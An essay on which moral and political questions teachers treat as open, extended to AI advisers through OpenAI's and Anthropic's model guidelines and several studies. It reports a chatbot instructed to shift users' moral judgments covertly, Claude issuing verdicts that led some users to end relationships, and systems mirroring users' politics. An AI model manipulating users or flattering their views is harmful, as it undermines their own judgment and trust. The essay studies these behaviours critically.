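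According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, the philosopher Emily Robertson separates disputes between experts and a large part of the public from disputes among experts alone, and says neither meets all her conditions for maximum controversy. The first category fits climate science, so a teacher who follows her could explain why so many people doubt it without suggesting that the scientists are undecided.

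A carbon tax charges for each ton of carbon dioxide emitted. The right rate is an open question by all the tests, but students can still make mistakes about what a given rate would cost. If a household is responsible for 10 tons a year, a tax of $50 a ton costs it $500 and a tax of $150 costs it $1,500, before any rebate. The teacher should correct a student who gets this wrong, but not one who thinks $1,500 is too much to ask of a family today for the sake of people born in 2100.

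The tests disagree most about same-sex marriage. Hand argues in *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?* that moral objections to homosexual acts are rationally indefensible, so the moral status of those acts isn't controversial. *Reading Task Controversial Issue* (2026), a set of study notes on the article, explains that he reaches this conclusion by rejecting three arguments that such acts are wrong. A better argument could still exist, though the failure to find one after centuries of debate is some evidence that it doesn't.

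Even if Hand is right that gay sex isn't wrong, it doesn't follow that the law should recognize same-sex marriage. Someone could see nothing wrong with gay relationships and still want the state to stop marrying anybody. Equality before the law gives a more direct argument for same-sex marriage, because a state that marries some couples needs a good reason to refuse others. Opponents say this argument assumes an answer to the real dispute, which is about what marriage is.

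Abortion probably counts as an open question on every test, for different reasons. People disagree about it. Careful philosophers defend incompatible views of what a fetus is and what a pregnant woman owes it. Public values include both protecting life and leaving people in control of their bodies, but they don't determine which should prevail. However, a person who thinks abortion is murder will see no more reason to treat it as open than to treat murder as open, and someone who thinks banning it denies women equality may object just as strongly to treating it as open.

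That slavery was wrong is settled today under every test, but students can still study the arguments for slavery in class. Widmer (2026), in *Addressing controversial ideas in philosophy class*, argues that students' moral discomfort with ideas such as Aristotle's "natural slavery" is a good starting point for studying those ideas critically. In Hand's terms, a teacher can aim for students both to understand Aristotle's argument and to reject it.

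### How questions move from open to settled

An open question can later be settled. Dearden's example was what the surface of the far side of the moon is like, which people could legitimately dispute until they had better evidence. He defined reason as the public knowledge and standards of proof developed by a given time, so he expected the list of open questions to change.

Hess and McAvoy describe a similar shift in political questions. American schools treated women's suffrage as an open question in 1910, but no teacher would do so now. Some of the teachers Hess and McAvoy studied already wanted to teach same-sex marriage as settled and regarded opposition to it as morally equivalent to racism. Bertucio observes that opponents of same-sex marriage see declaring the question settled as another attack in an ongoing conflict.

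Political questions can also reopen. The US Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to abortion in 1973 and overruled itself in 2022. A teacher who took the 1973 decision as proof that the moral question was settled would have been wrong even before 2022, because millions of people had never accepted the decision, and a ruling on what the law is doesn't oblige anyone to think the law is just.

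The history of slavery shows the danger of letting current opinion decide which questions are settled. In 1850, the behavioral test would have made slavery an open question if applied across the whole country, but might have made it a settled one, with the wrong answer, if applied only to what white South Carolinians said. Bertucio argues that Dearden's definition of reason has a similar fault, since it doesn't allow for a society whose prevailing moral reasoning is poor. Hand could avoid this by saying that the arguments for slavery were as bad in 1850 as they are now. But then a teacher can't rely on the accepted standards of her own time, and has to consider whether some of them are mistaken too.

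### Calling a question open is also a judgment

A teacher who tells her class that abortion is an open question hasn't said whether abortion is wrong, but she has rejected the view that the answer is as clear as it is for slavery. If a student objects, the teacher might try to be neutral about this too, by treating it as an open question whether abortion is an open question. Someone can dispute that as well, and so on without end.

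Dearden admitted that serious and mature people could disagree about what is controversial. He wondered whether a vote or experts could settle the question, and what those experts would be experts in. He was reassured that people usually agree on which matters are controversial. They often do agree that tax rates are controversial, but less often that abortion or same-sex marriage is.

The philosopher David Archard turned the problem into an objection to the epistemic test, arguing that whether a moral reason is good is itself open to rational discussion and that sincere, conscientious people may never agree about it. Hand answered that conscientious reasoners have agreed on important questions in most areas of life, including which moral reasons are good. Bertucio finds this hard to reconcile with public debates about abortion, euthanasia and torture. Cooling, in *The Epistemic Criterion*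 (2014), also accuses Hand of over-confidence in using the test. In *Revisited* (2025), Hand surveys the objections made since 2008 and argues that one of them, which he calls the value worry, fails.

Bertucio bases his own objection on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's view that modern moral debates never end because the two sides start from premises that can't be weighed against each other. If MacIntyre is right, a teacher who declares a moral question closed is only expressing her own assumptions. Bertucio concludes that the majority of educators, or the loudest of them, will decide which questions are open, so the epistemic test will become the behavioral one.

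That conclusion is too strong. A teacher who judges a view unreasonable can be wrong, but she is not just counting the people who hold it. She can give her reasons, and a student can show her an argument she missed. If every other teacher in the school disagrees with her, she can't use the behavioral test to learn who has the better argument.

She can also stop the regress without being neutral at every level. She withheld her view on abortion so that students could weigh the arguments for themselves, and they can still do that if she openly defends her decision to treat the question as open. But she can't honestly claim that this decision favors nobody.

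A teacher can defend her decision to leave a question open through what Warnick and Smith call "soft-directive" teaching. She says which position seems most reasonable to her and why, and asks the class to think hard about how she could be mistaken. Tillson worries that sustained advocacy of this kind can still press a belief on students when contrary beliefs are reasonable. His worry has less force if the teacher uses the method briefly to explain why she has left abortion open, not to argue for a view on it.

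Teachers can rely on experts more easily in science than in ethics. Tillson would have teachers teach something as true only when experts agree on it, partly because most teachers know the evidence only secondhand. This rule can exclude things that some people already know, since Darwin may have known that evolution was true while other biologists still disputed it. But a chemistry teacher can follow it. Moral philosophers have studied the arguments about abortion more closely than most people, yet they disagree. A citizen who rejects their conclusions isn't ignorant in the way that someone who rejects the periodic table is.

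### Where official rules draw the line

Governments and school authorities can't wait for philosophers to agree. In Germany, many educators follow the Beutelsbach Consensus, which came out of a 1976 conference of civic educators from rival political camps. Under its three principles, teachers must not overwhelm students to make them adopt an opinion, must present as controversial what is controversial in scholarship and politics, and should help students analyze a political situation and their own interests in it. The text treats the teacher's opinions as relatively unimportant because the class will hear opposing views anyway, so it restricts persuading students more than sharing an opinion with them.

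The second principle resembles the behavioral test, but the phrase "scholarship and politics" makes it ambiguous. If a party in parliament denies that humans are warming the planet, the question is controversial in politics but not among scientists. A sensible teacher would report both facts.

In England, the Education Act 1996 requires schools to forbid the promotion of partisan political views in teaching. When political issues come up, schools must take reasonably practicable steps to offer pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views. The Act doesn't list the political issues, but the government's 2022 guidance on political impartiality gives examples. Under the guidance, schools needn't balance climate science with claims that the climate isn't changing, but they should teach the possible solutions in a balanced way. The epistemic test draws the same line between the cause of climate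 change and the carbon tax.

On racism, the same guidance seems closer to the public values test, because it appeals to principles that British society shares. It also advises teachers not to express their political views to pupils unless they are confident that this won't amount to promoting those views. A teacher in England may therefore answer the boy who asks how she voted, but the guidance gives her good reason not to.

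English schools also have a duty to promote "fundamental British values," which *Teaching about Terrorism* (2023) lists as democracy, the rule of law, individual liberty, and mutual respect and tolerance of people with different faiths and beliefs. Teachers may not undermine these values, yet official advice also encourages them to discuss controversial issues with students, including issues about the values themselves. A student might say that judges should never be able to overrule an elected government, using one listed value, democracy, to question another, the rule of law. The list can give a teacher grounds to oppose a student who wants to abolish elections, but it is less help when the values conflict.

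No national rule requires American schools to teach political issues in a balanced way. Instead, governments have singled out particular subjects. Torres reports that between 2021 and 2023, conservative legislatures in 18 states passed laws on how schools teach about race, gender and American history. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened, in Executive Order 14190, to withhold federal money from schools for what it called illegal and discriminatory treatment and indoctrination, including indoctrination based on "gender ideology." Rules like these don't give teachers a general test for whether a question is open, and they leave them to guess how close a discussion may come to the forbidden ideas.

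American teachers have little constitutional protection when they answer a student's question. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled against Deborah Mayer, an Indiana teacher who lost her job. During a lesson on current events, a student had asked whether she took part in political demonstrations. She said she had honked her horn when she passed a "Honk for Peace" sign at a protest against the Iraq war. The court held that a school can control what its teachers say in class because it pays them to teach. Under this reasoning, whether a question is open has no legal relevance. A school could forbid a teacher to disclose a view even if every philosopher would allow the disclosure. The ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, the three states that Hess and McAvoy studied.

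### One standard in two kinds of district

Rules requiring impartiality have little effect unless somebody enforces them, and in American schools parents and local voters often do. Torres's 2026 paper suggests that they do so unevenly. He put his questions to 537 of the 1,080 American adults in the Harvard CAPS-Harris Poll on March 11 and 12, 2025. Among those asked, 59% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans supported political neutrality in public schools.

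Respondents were less consistent about their own schools. About 47% didn't know whether schools in their area promoted liberal or conservative views. Of those who thought they knew, 69% said the schools did. Among the 66 Democrats and Republicans who thought local schools promoted their own side's views, 71% approved, while 75% of the 83 who thought the schools promoted the other side's views objected.

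In the experiment about a tenth-grade teacher, Torres compared 127 partisans who read that the teacher backed their own party's candidate with 137 who read that the teacher backed the other party's. The disapproval rate was 35% in the first group and 55% in the second. This gap is the basis for Torres's suggestion that liberal and conservative districts could diverge.

His figures allow a rough estimate of the pressure. If they hold equally for both parties, then in a district where 80% of partisans are Democrats, about 39% of partisans would disapprove of a teacher who announced support for Harris (0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 55%), and 51% would disapprove of one who announced support for Trump (0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 35%). The two figures would be reversed in a district where 80% are Republicans.

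A gap of 12 points is modest, and both teachers would annoy a lot of people. Complaints probably come from the angriest parents rather than average ones, so the difference in complaints could be much larger or smaller than the difference in disapproval. Torres didn't ask whether anyone would contact a school. He also didn't preregister his analysis, and the effect disappeared when he grouped respondents by their opinion of Trump instead of by party. The drift he describes is a plausible prediction, but nobody has yet measured it in classrooms.

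The same pressure could also affect which questions teachers regard as open. In a liberal district, few parents will complain if a teacher treats same-sex marriage as settled, but a teacher who presents it as open may have to explain herself to the principal. In a conservative district, the teacher who treats it as settled is more likely to get complaints. Teachers in both districts could sincerely believe that they take no side on open questions, yet their students would learn different things about which questions are open.

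## What AI advisers are told to do and how they affect users' moral views

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a Rogerian therapist, mostly by rephrasing what people typed as questions. Some people confided in ELIZA even though it had no opinions to withhold.

People now take hard questions to AI advisers, which are AI systems, usually chatbots, consulted about what to do or believe. Most run on large language models, programs that learn to write from enormous amounts of text, including many opinions about divorce, abortion and elections. If a man thinking of leaving his wife asks a chatbot whether that would be wrong, it could produce a confident yes, a confident no or a list of considerations. The company that developed the model influences which of these he gets, partly by writing down how the model should behave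 and training it to comply.

### OpenAI's default

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains the company's instructions for the models behind ChatGPT. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells its models to answer factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, from the best evidence. When a user asks a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. If there are several significant views, it should give the strongest arguments for each.

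OpenAI also forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Its examples of steering include concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasizing some viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics. The rule resembles what Kelly called neutral impartiality in teachers, and it covers hidden steering as well as stated opinions. However, a model could slant its answers without pursuing any agenda, because the text it learned from was slanted. It would then resemble the teacher who makes partisan remarks without noticing, and the rule might not apply.

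OpenAI makes exceptions for settled questions. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should say clearly that these are wrong. It should also answer plainly when there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective. For example, it should say yes if asked whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. Even on such questions, OpenAI doesn't want the model to issue blanket condemnations or try to persuade the user.

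To apply these exceptions, a model has to decide which questions are settled. OpenAI's instructions mix several of the tests that philosophers of education proposed for teachers. The exception for human rights resembles the public values test, and the phrase "valid opposing perspective" suggests the epistemic test. OpenAI also tells the model to give each position attention in proportion to both its acceptance and its evidential support, which combines the behavioral and epistemic tests. If 40% of a country rejects a well-supported scientific finding, the doubters would get 40% of the answer based on acceptance but might get only a sentence based on evidence. OpenAI doesn't specify how much weight to give acceptance and evidence.

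OpenAI's main reason for the default is that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and personal identity. It says the goal of an AI assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it," and admits that some people will object when a model stays neutral about something they consider wrong. Unlike Rogers's argument, OpenAI's doesn't depend on people choosing well when left to themselves.

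In a March 2026 post about the *Model Spec*, OpenAI makes a related argument about its own power. It says it wants models to follow a fixed order of authority among instructions. If it instead trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." A genetic counselor who tells every couple to have the test influences only her own clients, but one company's moral opinions could reach hundreds of millions of people.

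### How the default works in examples

OpenAI applies similar restraint to personal decisions. In one example, a user's feelings have changed and the question is whether things are over. OpenAI approves of a reply that asks the user to think back to when things started to change. It rejects a reply that says things are over and it's time to move on, because that answers the question for the user. Rogers and his critics would probably have recognized his method in the approved reply, but the critics would want to know what happens if the user has already thought back, is still undecided and wants advice.

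Some of the other examples are less neutral than they look. When a user asks whether it's okay to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI approves of an enthusiastic yes that mentions freedom and national values. It rejects a reply that recommends critical reflection on the country's history, because this implies there is a correct way to celebrate. The user probably wants reassurance, so a lecture would be unhelpful. But the enthusiastic reply also takes a side in a disagreement about national holidays, the more popular one.

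OpenAI elsewhere describes the goal as "objectivity by default," especially on topics with competing political, cultural or ideological viewpoints. Objectivity is an odd name for declining to answer a moral question, because someone who thinks morality is objective may believe that the objective answer to the question about euthanasia is yes.

OpenAI doesn't claim that its models always follow these instructions. On its alignment blog, it reports compliance with the *Model Spec* of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These are the company's own measurements, and they cover the whole document, so a model that scores 87% overall could do much better or worse on moral questions.

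The company also revises the document often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for August 18, 2026 list new guidance on relationships with teenagers and on false premises, but list no change to the default on moral questions. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* list another update, dated October 29, 2026, so the wording of the default may have changed since the 2025 version.

### Having no opinion and declining to give one

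In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks, "Do you believe in affirmative action?" In one approved reply, the model starts by saying it has no opinions on the subject and offers to present varying perspectives. In another, it says it believes the topic is complex, summarizes both sides and asks for the user's view.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a somewhat different approach in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side of moral and political divides. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If a user asks directly for its view, Claude may politely decline to give it while acknowledging that it has one.

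The difference resembles the one between a therapist who pretends to have no opinion about a client's marriage and one who says he would rather not share his. People dispute whether a language model can hold opinions. But suppose a model supports affirmative action in 95 of 100 attempts when forced to choose. Whether or not this tendency counts as an opinion, a user who is told that the model has none may not think to check its summary for a slant. Under Anthropic's approach, the user at least learns that the summary may be slanted, though not in which direction.

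Anthropic limits this reticence mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some users won't like it. Anthropic also treats deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty. To follow this closely, a model would need to tell users why it is declining to give a view, since "it's complicated" can easily be such an answer.

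Anthropic wants Claude to show restraint partly because it talks with so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society much more than one person doing the same. Anthropic also suggests a test for manipulation, which is whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. If it wouldn't be, something has probably gone wrong. A genetic counselor could use the same test before describing hospital admissions at length to a couple who are considering a pregnancy.

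### Who can change the default

Users can ask OpenAI's models to drop their neutrality. If someone writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change his mind, OpenAI wants the model to argue for taxes and considers it a mistake to reply that the user is entitled to his opinion. Here the user has knowingly chosen to hear one side.

Developers who build applications on OpenAI's models can also change the default. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the approved answer is no, followed by an argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. It adds that some forms of intentional deception violate its usage policies, and that third parties shouldn't be able to introduce such biases where users expect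 objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT itself.

A user of the developer's application therefore learns what position the model is taking but not who chose it. This is worse than hearing a teacher's opinion, because the user may mistake a conclusion that a stranger wrote in advance for an AI system's impartial one.

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which directs US agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

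The order covers federal purchases, so it doesn't require a company to make its public chatbot neutral, though a company may not want to maintain two versions. It makes an exception for judgments that users can find out about, so a developer can comply by disclosing a view. That is closer to the feminist therapists' rule than to strict neutrality. A vendor could meet the disclosure requirement with documents such as a model's standing instructions, which few federal employees are likely to read before asking a question.

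The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Americans disagree about whether that is a dogma or a reasonable application of equality, so the example favors one side. The German and British rules for schools are better in this respect because they don't name one side's position as the thing to avoid.

### A chatbot told to seem neutral

A model can follow every rule about stating opinions and still change a user's mind. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested this with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Each participant rated how immoral eight events were on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a judge takes a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

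After rating an event, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again. Four of the eight conversations were about the event, and the other four were controls about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Participants spoke aloud and read the chatbot's replies on a screen. Both chatbots used the same language model, made by the Chinese company ByteDance.

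The researchers instructed the first chatbot to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and subtly influence the participant's rating of an event. The chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, and it picked a direction at random when the rating was exactly 5. To raise a rating, it brought up matters such as foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role. To lower one, it brought up situational pressure, good motives and the chance of putting things right. It was told to use questions and comparisons, avoid taking sides, and never reveal which way it was pushing.

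These are the average ratings of the participants who also answered a follow-up questionnaire 14 to 16 days later:

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter judgment (26 participants) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient judgment (47 participants) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot discussed something else (47 participants) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

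The push toward strictness immediately raised ratings by about 1.3 points, and the push toward leniency lowered them by about half a point. Both differences remained two weeks later. The effects just after the conversations were large, ranging from d = 0.735 to d = 1.576. For the stricter judgments at follow-up, the abstract gives d = 2.069 but the results section gives 2.269, so the differences in scale points are safer to rely on.

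The chatbot worked like the therapist who keeps asking a man what he wants and never asks what he owes his wife. It asked participants for their reasons, restated them respectfully and ended each reply with a question. An observer who counted statements of opinion, as researchers have done with genetic counselors, might have rated these conversations as nondirective. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an adviser can change people's moral judgments through its choice of questions and considerations, without stating the view it is promoting.

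### What the control condition leaves open

The conversations about dogs and cats show that rating the same event twice within a few minutes didn't by itself change participants' ratings much. They leave open whether ratings would have changed if participants had discussed the event with a chatbot that didn't push them in either direction.

This matters because the chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, except when they started there. Someone who gives the teacher with the ruler an 8 has probably thought mainly about the child. A fair-minded chatbot might remind him of the teacher's difficulties during a five-minute conversation. Someone who gave her a 2 might start thinking about the child. Both would then move toward the middle, as in the experiment, even if the chatbot hadn't tried to change their ratings. The researchers could have ruled this out by having the chatbot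 push some people further in the direction they already leaned.

Ratings can also drift toward the middle without any conversation, an effect called regression to the mean. People who give an unusually high rating one day tend to give a lower one later, because the first rating was partly due to chance. To check for this, Teng and colleagues compared high-rated events across the two conditions and, separately, low-rated events. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had moved only when the chatbot pushed, which supports a real short-term effect.

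The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the next two weeks, the ratings of high-rated control events fell significantly, even though nobody had argued for leniency about them, so some of the lenient shift at follow-up might have happened without persuasion. The persuaded ratings stayed down while the control ratings fell. The researchers take this as a sign that persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two conditions shrank.

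Their overall measure of persuasion has a related problem. In the persuasion condition, it counts any movement in the direction of the chatbot's push as positive, whether the rating rises or falls, but in the control condition it counts rises as positive and falls as negative. For example, if one rating drifts from 8 to 7 and another from 4 to 4.5, each changes by 12.5%. The average score would be 12.5% in the persuasion condition, if the chatbot had pushed each rating the way it moved, but zero in the control condition. At follow-up, the measure averaged 15.8% for persuasion and 3.0% for control, and drift could account for part of that difference.

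The paper also describes the effects as strengthening over two weeks. The average ratings did move slightly further in the direction of the push between the end of the conversation and the follow-up, but these changes weren't statistically significant.

The study shows that participants changed their judgments about particular cases, but it does not support the abstract's suggestion that they changed their "foundational moral values." The researchers chose events that people in a pilot study had found moderately immoral, so that ratings could move either way. A participant could decide that a judge's friendship with a defendant matters less than they first thought and still value fairness in courts as much as before. The chatbot also had no consistent effect on how much punishment participants thought people deserved. The changes in judgment are still important because users usually ask AI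 advisers about particular cases.

Participants may not have noticed the persuasion, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers infer that participants were unaware of it because they rated the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. But a person can notice that a chatbot keeps making excuses for a teacher and still like it as much as one that chats about cats. A better test would have been to ask participants afterward what they thought each chatbot was trying to do.

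### Users who ask for moral verdicts

The Hong Kong chatbot hid its aim because the researchers told it to. In ordinary use, assistants sometimes openly give users the verdicts they ask for. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones.

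The researchers looked for, among other things, "value judgment distortion potential," which arises when a user delegates moral judgments to the AI. In severe cases, the user does this systematically, for example by saying that he trusts only the AI's ethical guidance. Anthropic reports severe cases in roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations, or about 700 of the 1.5 million. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have about 48,000 severe cases a day. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations across the three kinds of distortion they studied.

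The risk was greatest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About 8% of them had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, which also include false beliefs about reality and actions that don't fit the user's values. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

In one group of severe cases, users asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "what should I do" about their romantic relationships, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users that they had to leave or should block someone. Users generally accepted these verdicts without thinking them through for themselves, and some ended relationships based on them. Claude had usually heard only one side, like the therapist who has never met his client's wife, but its judgments weren't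 as modest as they should have been.

Claude clearly wasn't being nondirective in these conversations. They took place the month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they can't show whether models trained on it do better. But they do show that many users want to know who is right and rarely push back when an assistant tells them, so influence hidden behind a neutral manner isn't the only practical problem.

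The study can't establish how many users changed their moral views. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user's regret. They found none for value judgments, but they found them for actions in 0.018% of conversations, including some in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then said things like "it wasn't me." Regret about an action is easier to find this way, because a badly received message gives the user a reason to come back and complain. A user who has adopted Claude's opinion of his wife may never recognize it as Claude's, and if he does, he has little reason to say so in the same conversation.

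The categories also favor nondirectiveness. A conversation gets the lowest rating if the AI helps the user clarify his values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment. Even occasional requests for the AI's opinion on values can raise the rating to mild. The researchers cite Rogers to support the view that each person has to discover his own values, and argue that an AI that substitutes its judgments for the user's risks disempowering him, even with good intentions. Someone who rejects Rogers's theory could regard some of the mild cases as sensible requests for a second opinion.

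The severe cases are harder to defend in this way, since a user who trusts only the AI's ethical guidance has stopped comparing opinions. Still, the researchers don't treat all deference as harmful. They ask whether it leads people to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that don't fit their own values. They can seldom tell from a transcript what those values were before the conversation, so most of their figures measure the potential for these effects.

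### What users reward

Developers have often used people's ratings of answers to train their models, and these ratings may encourage the wrong behavior. In a separate set of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training by how much people are expected to like them. Although its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for distortion.

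Satisfied clients can mislead therapists too, but a therapist who learns that clients enjoy hearing their spouses criticized can choose not to criticize them. A company that trains a model to earn high ratings may teach it to criticize spouses without anyone deciding that it should. The company can prevent this by also training the model on written norms, if it gives them enough weight when they conflict with what users like.

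In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. Users may have come to trust AI more, or different kinds of users may have started leaving ratings, so the increase isn't good evidence that newer models gave more verdicts.

Some users are probably at more risk than others. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Distortion was more common when users were vulnerable, treated the AI as an authority, or were emotionally attached to it. Like the helpless parents whom some geneticists agree to advise, a user in crisis has a strong claim to be helped but may be the least able to question what the AI tells him.

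### Whether stating the view makes a difference

Neither study tests whether an AI adviser affects users differently when it states its own view. In the Hong Kong experiment, the chatbot did not disclose its aim to anyone it tried to persuade. In the Claude conversations, users were not randomly assigned to hear a verdict, and those who asked for one may have been unusually ready to accept it.

Teng and colleagues cite two other studies that are partly relevant. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that the language model GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on political issues when it had personal information about its opponents. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) found that biased AI writing assistants shifted users' attitudes on social issues even when users had been warned about the bias. The second result counts against Journell's argument that people can discount a slant once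 they know about it. However, a general warning differs from an adviser saying during a conversation, "I think he should stay with his wife, and here is what I'm least sure about."

A direct test would give everyone the same arguments about a moral question and randomize only whether the AI adds a sentence stating its conclusion. If people who saw the sentence moved further toward that conclusion, disclosure would be adding the AI's authority to its arguments. If they moved less, knowing the AI's view would be helping them discount its arguments. The test should include slanted arguments as well as balanced ones, because a balanced set gives people little to discount.

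The test would need many more than 53 people, because one added sentence probably has a small effect. By a common rule of thumb, a study comparing two groups needs about 16/d² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. For a small effect of d = 0.2, that is 400 people per group, or 1,600 for all four combinations of slanted or balanced arguments with a stated or withheld view. Testing whether disclosure works differently with slanted arguments than with balanced ones would take even more people.

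## Which lessons carry over to AI advisers

Until someone runs a test like that, designers of AI advisers can learn from professions that have long debated disclosure, but they should check whether the reason for each rule applies to chatbots before adopting it. A teacher keeps her vote to herself partly because she grades her students, which most chatbots don't do. A genetic counselor avoids describing a condition only by its hospital admissions because a one-sided description can sway a couple. That concern carries over to chatbots, which can write such a description in seconds.

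Five lessons from the professions are worth testing this way. Staying silent isn't the same as being neutral. Practitioners shouldn't decide whether to withhold a view based on what the view is. They should treat open questions differently from settled ones. Giving an opinion when asked is different from volunteering one. Practitioners who disclose a view should also explain its limits.

### Silence and selective answers

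An AI adviser that stays silent is no more neutral than a person who does. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out that the people who write training texts and rate a model's answers have political leanings, and that a moderate position is still a political position. They add that taking no position favors whichever side is already stronger.

That last claim depends on the situation. If a user asks out of curiosity whether abortion is wrong and the adviser gives no verdict, it's hard to say who gains. But suppose a pregnant woman asks whether she may refuse the abortion her husband is demanding. If she gets only a balanced list of considerations, her husband keeps his advantage. The adviser could tell her that the decision is hers without saying whether abortion is wrong.

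Fisher and colleagues think developers should still aim for neutrality. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree," and describe eight ways to approximate it. The table adds a rough human counterpart for each.

| Technique | What it involves | Nearest human counterpart | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The AI declines to answer | A teacher who keeps politics out of class | Users may miss information they need |
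| Avoidance | The AI gives related facts but no answer | A counselor who answers "What would you do?" with statistics | The facts may look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The AI presents every reasonable view | A teacher who practices neutral impartiality | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | A label tells users that an answer is biased | A teacher who says her view is one of many | The answer can still sway users |
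| Uniform neutrality | The AI treats all users, and similar topics, alike | A therapist who never gives any client an opinion on divorce | Advice becomes generic |
| Reflective neutrality | The AI mirrors each user's leanings | A therapist who repeats a patient's thoughts | It can reinforce users' biases |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's leanings | A feminist therapist who states her values at the start | The system can still sway users who know its leanings |
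| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among systems with different leanings | A school whose teachers wear different campaign buttons | Contradictory answers can confuse users |

Rogers's reflections were neutral because he restated a client's feelings without approving or disapproving of them. Fisher and colleagues took the idea of reflective neutrality from therapy, but their version leaves out this condition. If a man says he is afraid of breaking a promise, a therapist can reflect the feeling by replying, "You're afraid of breaking your promise," but "You're right to be afraid" would be agreeing with him. An AI adviser that agrees with every user is not neutral, because it takes a side in every conversation.

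Some current systems come close to this. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations between scripted users and six AI systems. The users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed through small talk. They asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's system took positions that mirrored each user's, while Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. xAI's Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost no one else. When it answered those conservatives, it didn't move toward their views.

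An AI adviser that mainly answers users on one side resembles a counselor who speaks up only when she approves of a choice. Anyone who knew the pattern could learn something from its silence, but each user sees only one side of the pattern. As another example, Timoneda cites Urman and Makhortykh (2025), who found that Google's consumer chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when they asked in Russian, but only 19% in English.

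Like a human adviser, an AI shouldn't decide whether to withhold its view based on what the view is. It also shouldn't decide based on the user's politics. This is easier to enforce with a chatbot than with a genetic counselor, because an auditor can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times and change only the user's politics.

The audit also included a question with nothing at stake, whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and every system accommodated the user on it. Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is a policy, not an inability to take sides. "Policy" here includes habits from training, so an uneven pattern doesn't prove that anyone at the company wanted it.

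### Settled questions, requests and limits

In the same audit, five of the six systems maintained their positions on climate change and Nazism with every user. Grok conceded the most to climate skeptics. Most of these systems therefore already treat open and settled questions differently, at least in clear cases.

Fisher and colleagues found less consistency in older models. They turned articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions that they thought deserved a direct answer. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of them directly, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several perspectives on 68.8% and avoided another 16.7%. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and people checked only a small sample. Presenting several perspectives also isn't always a mistake, since reasonable people dispute the Declaration's right to paid holidays far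 more than its ban on slavery.

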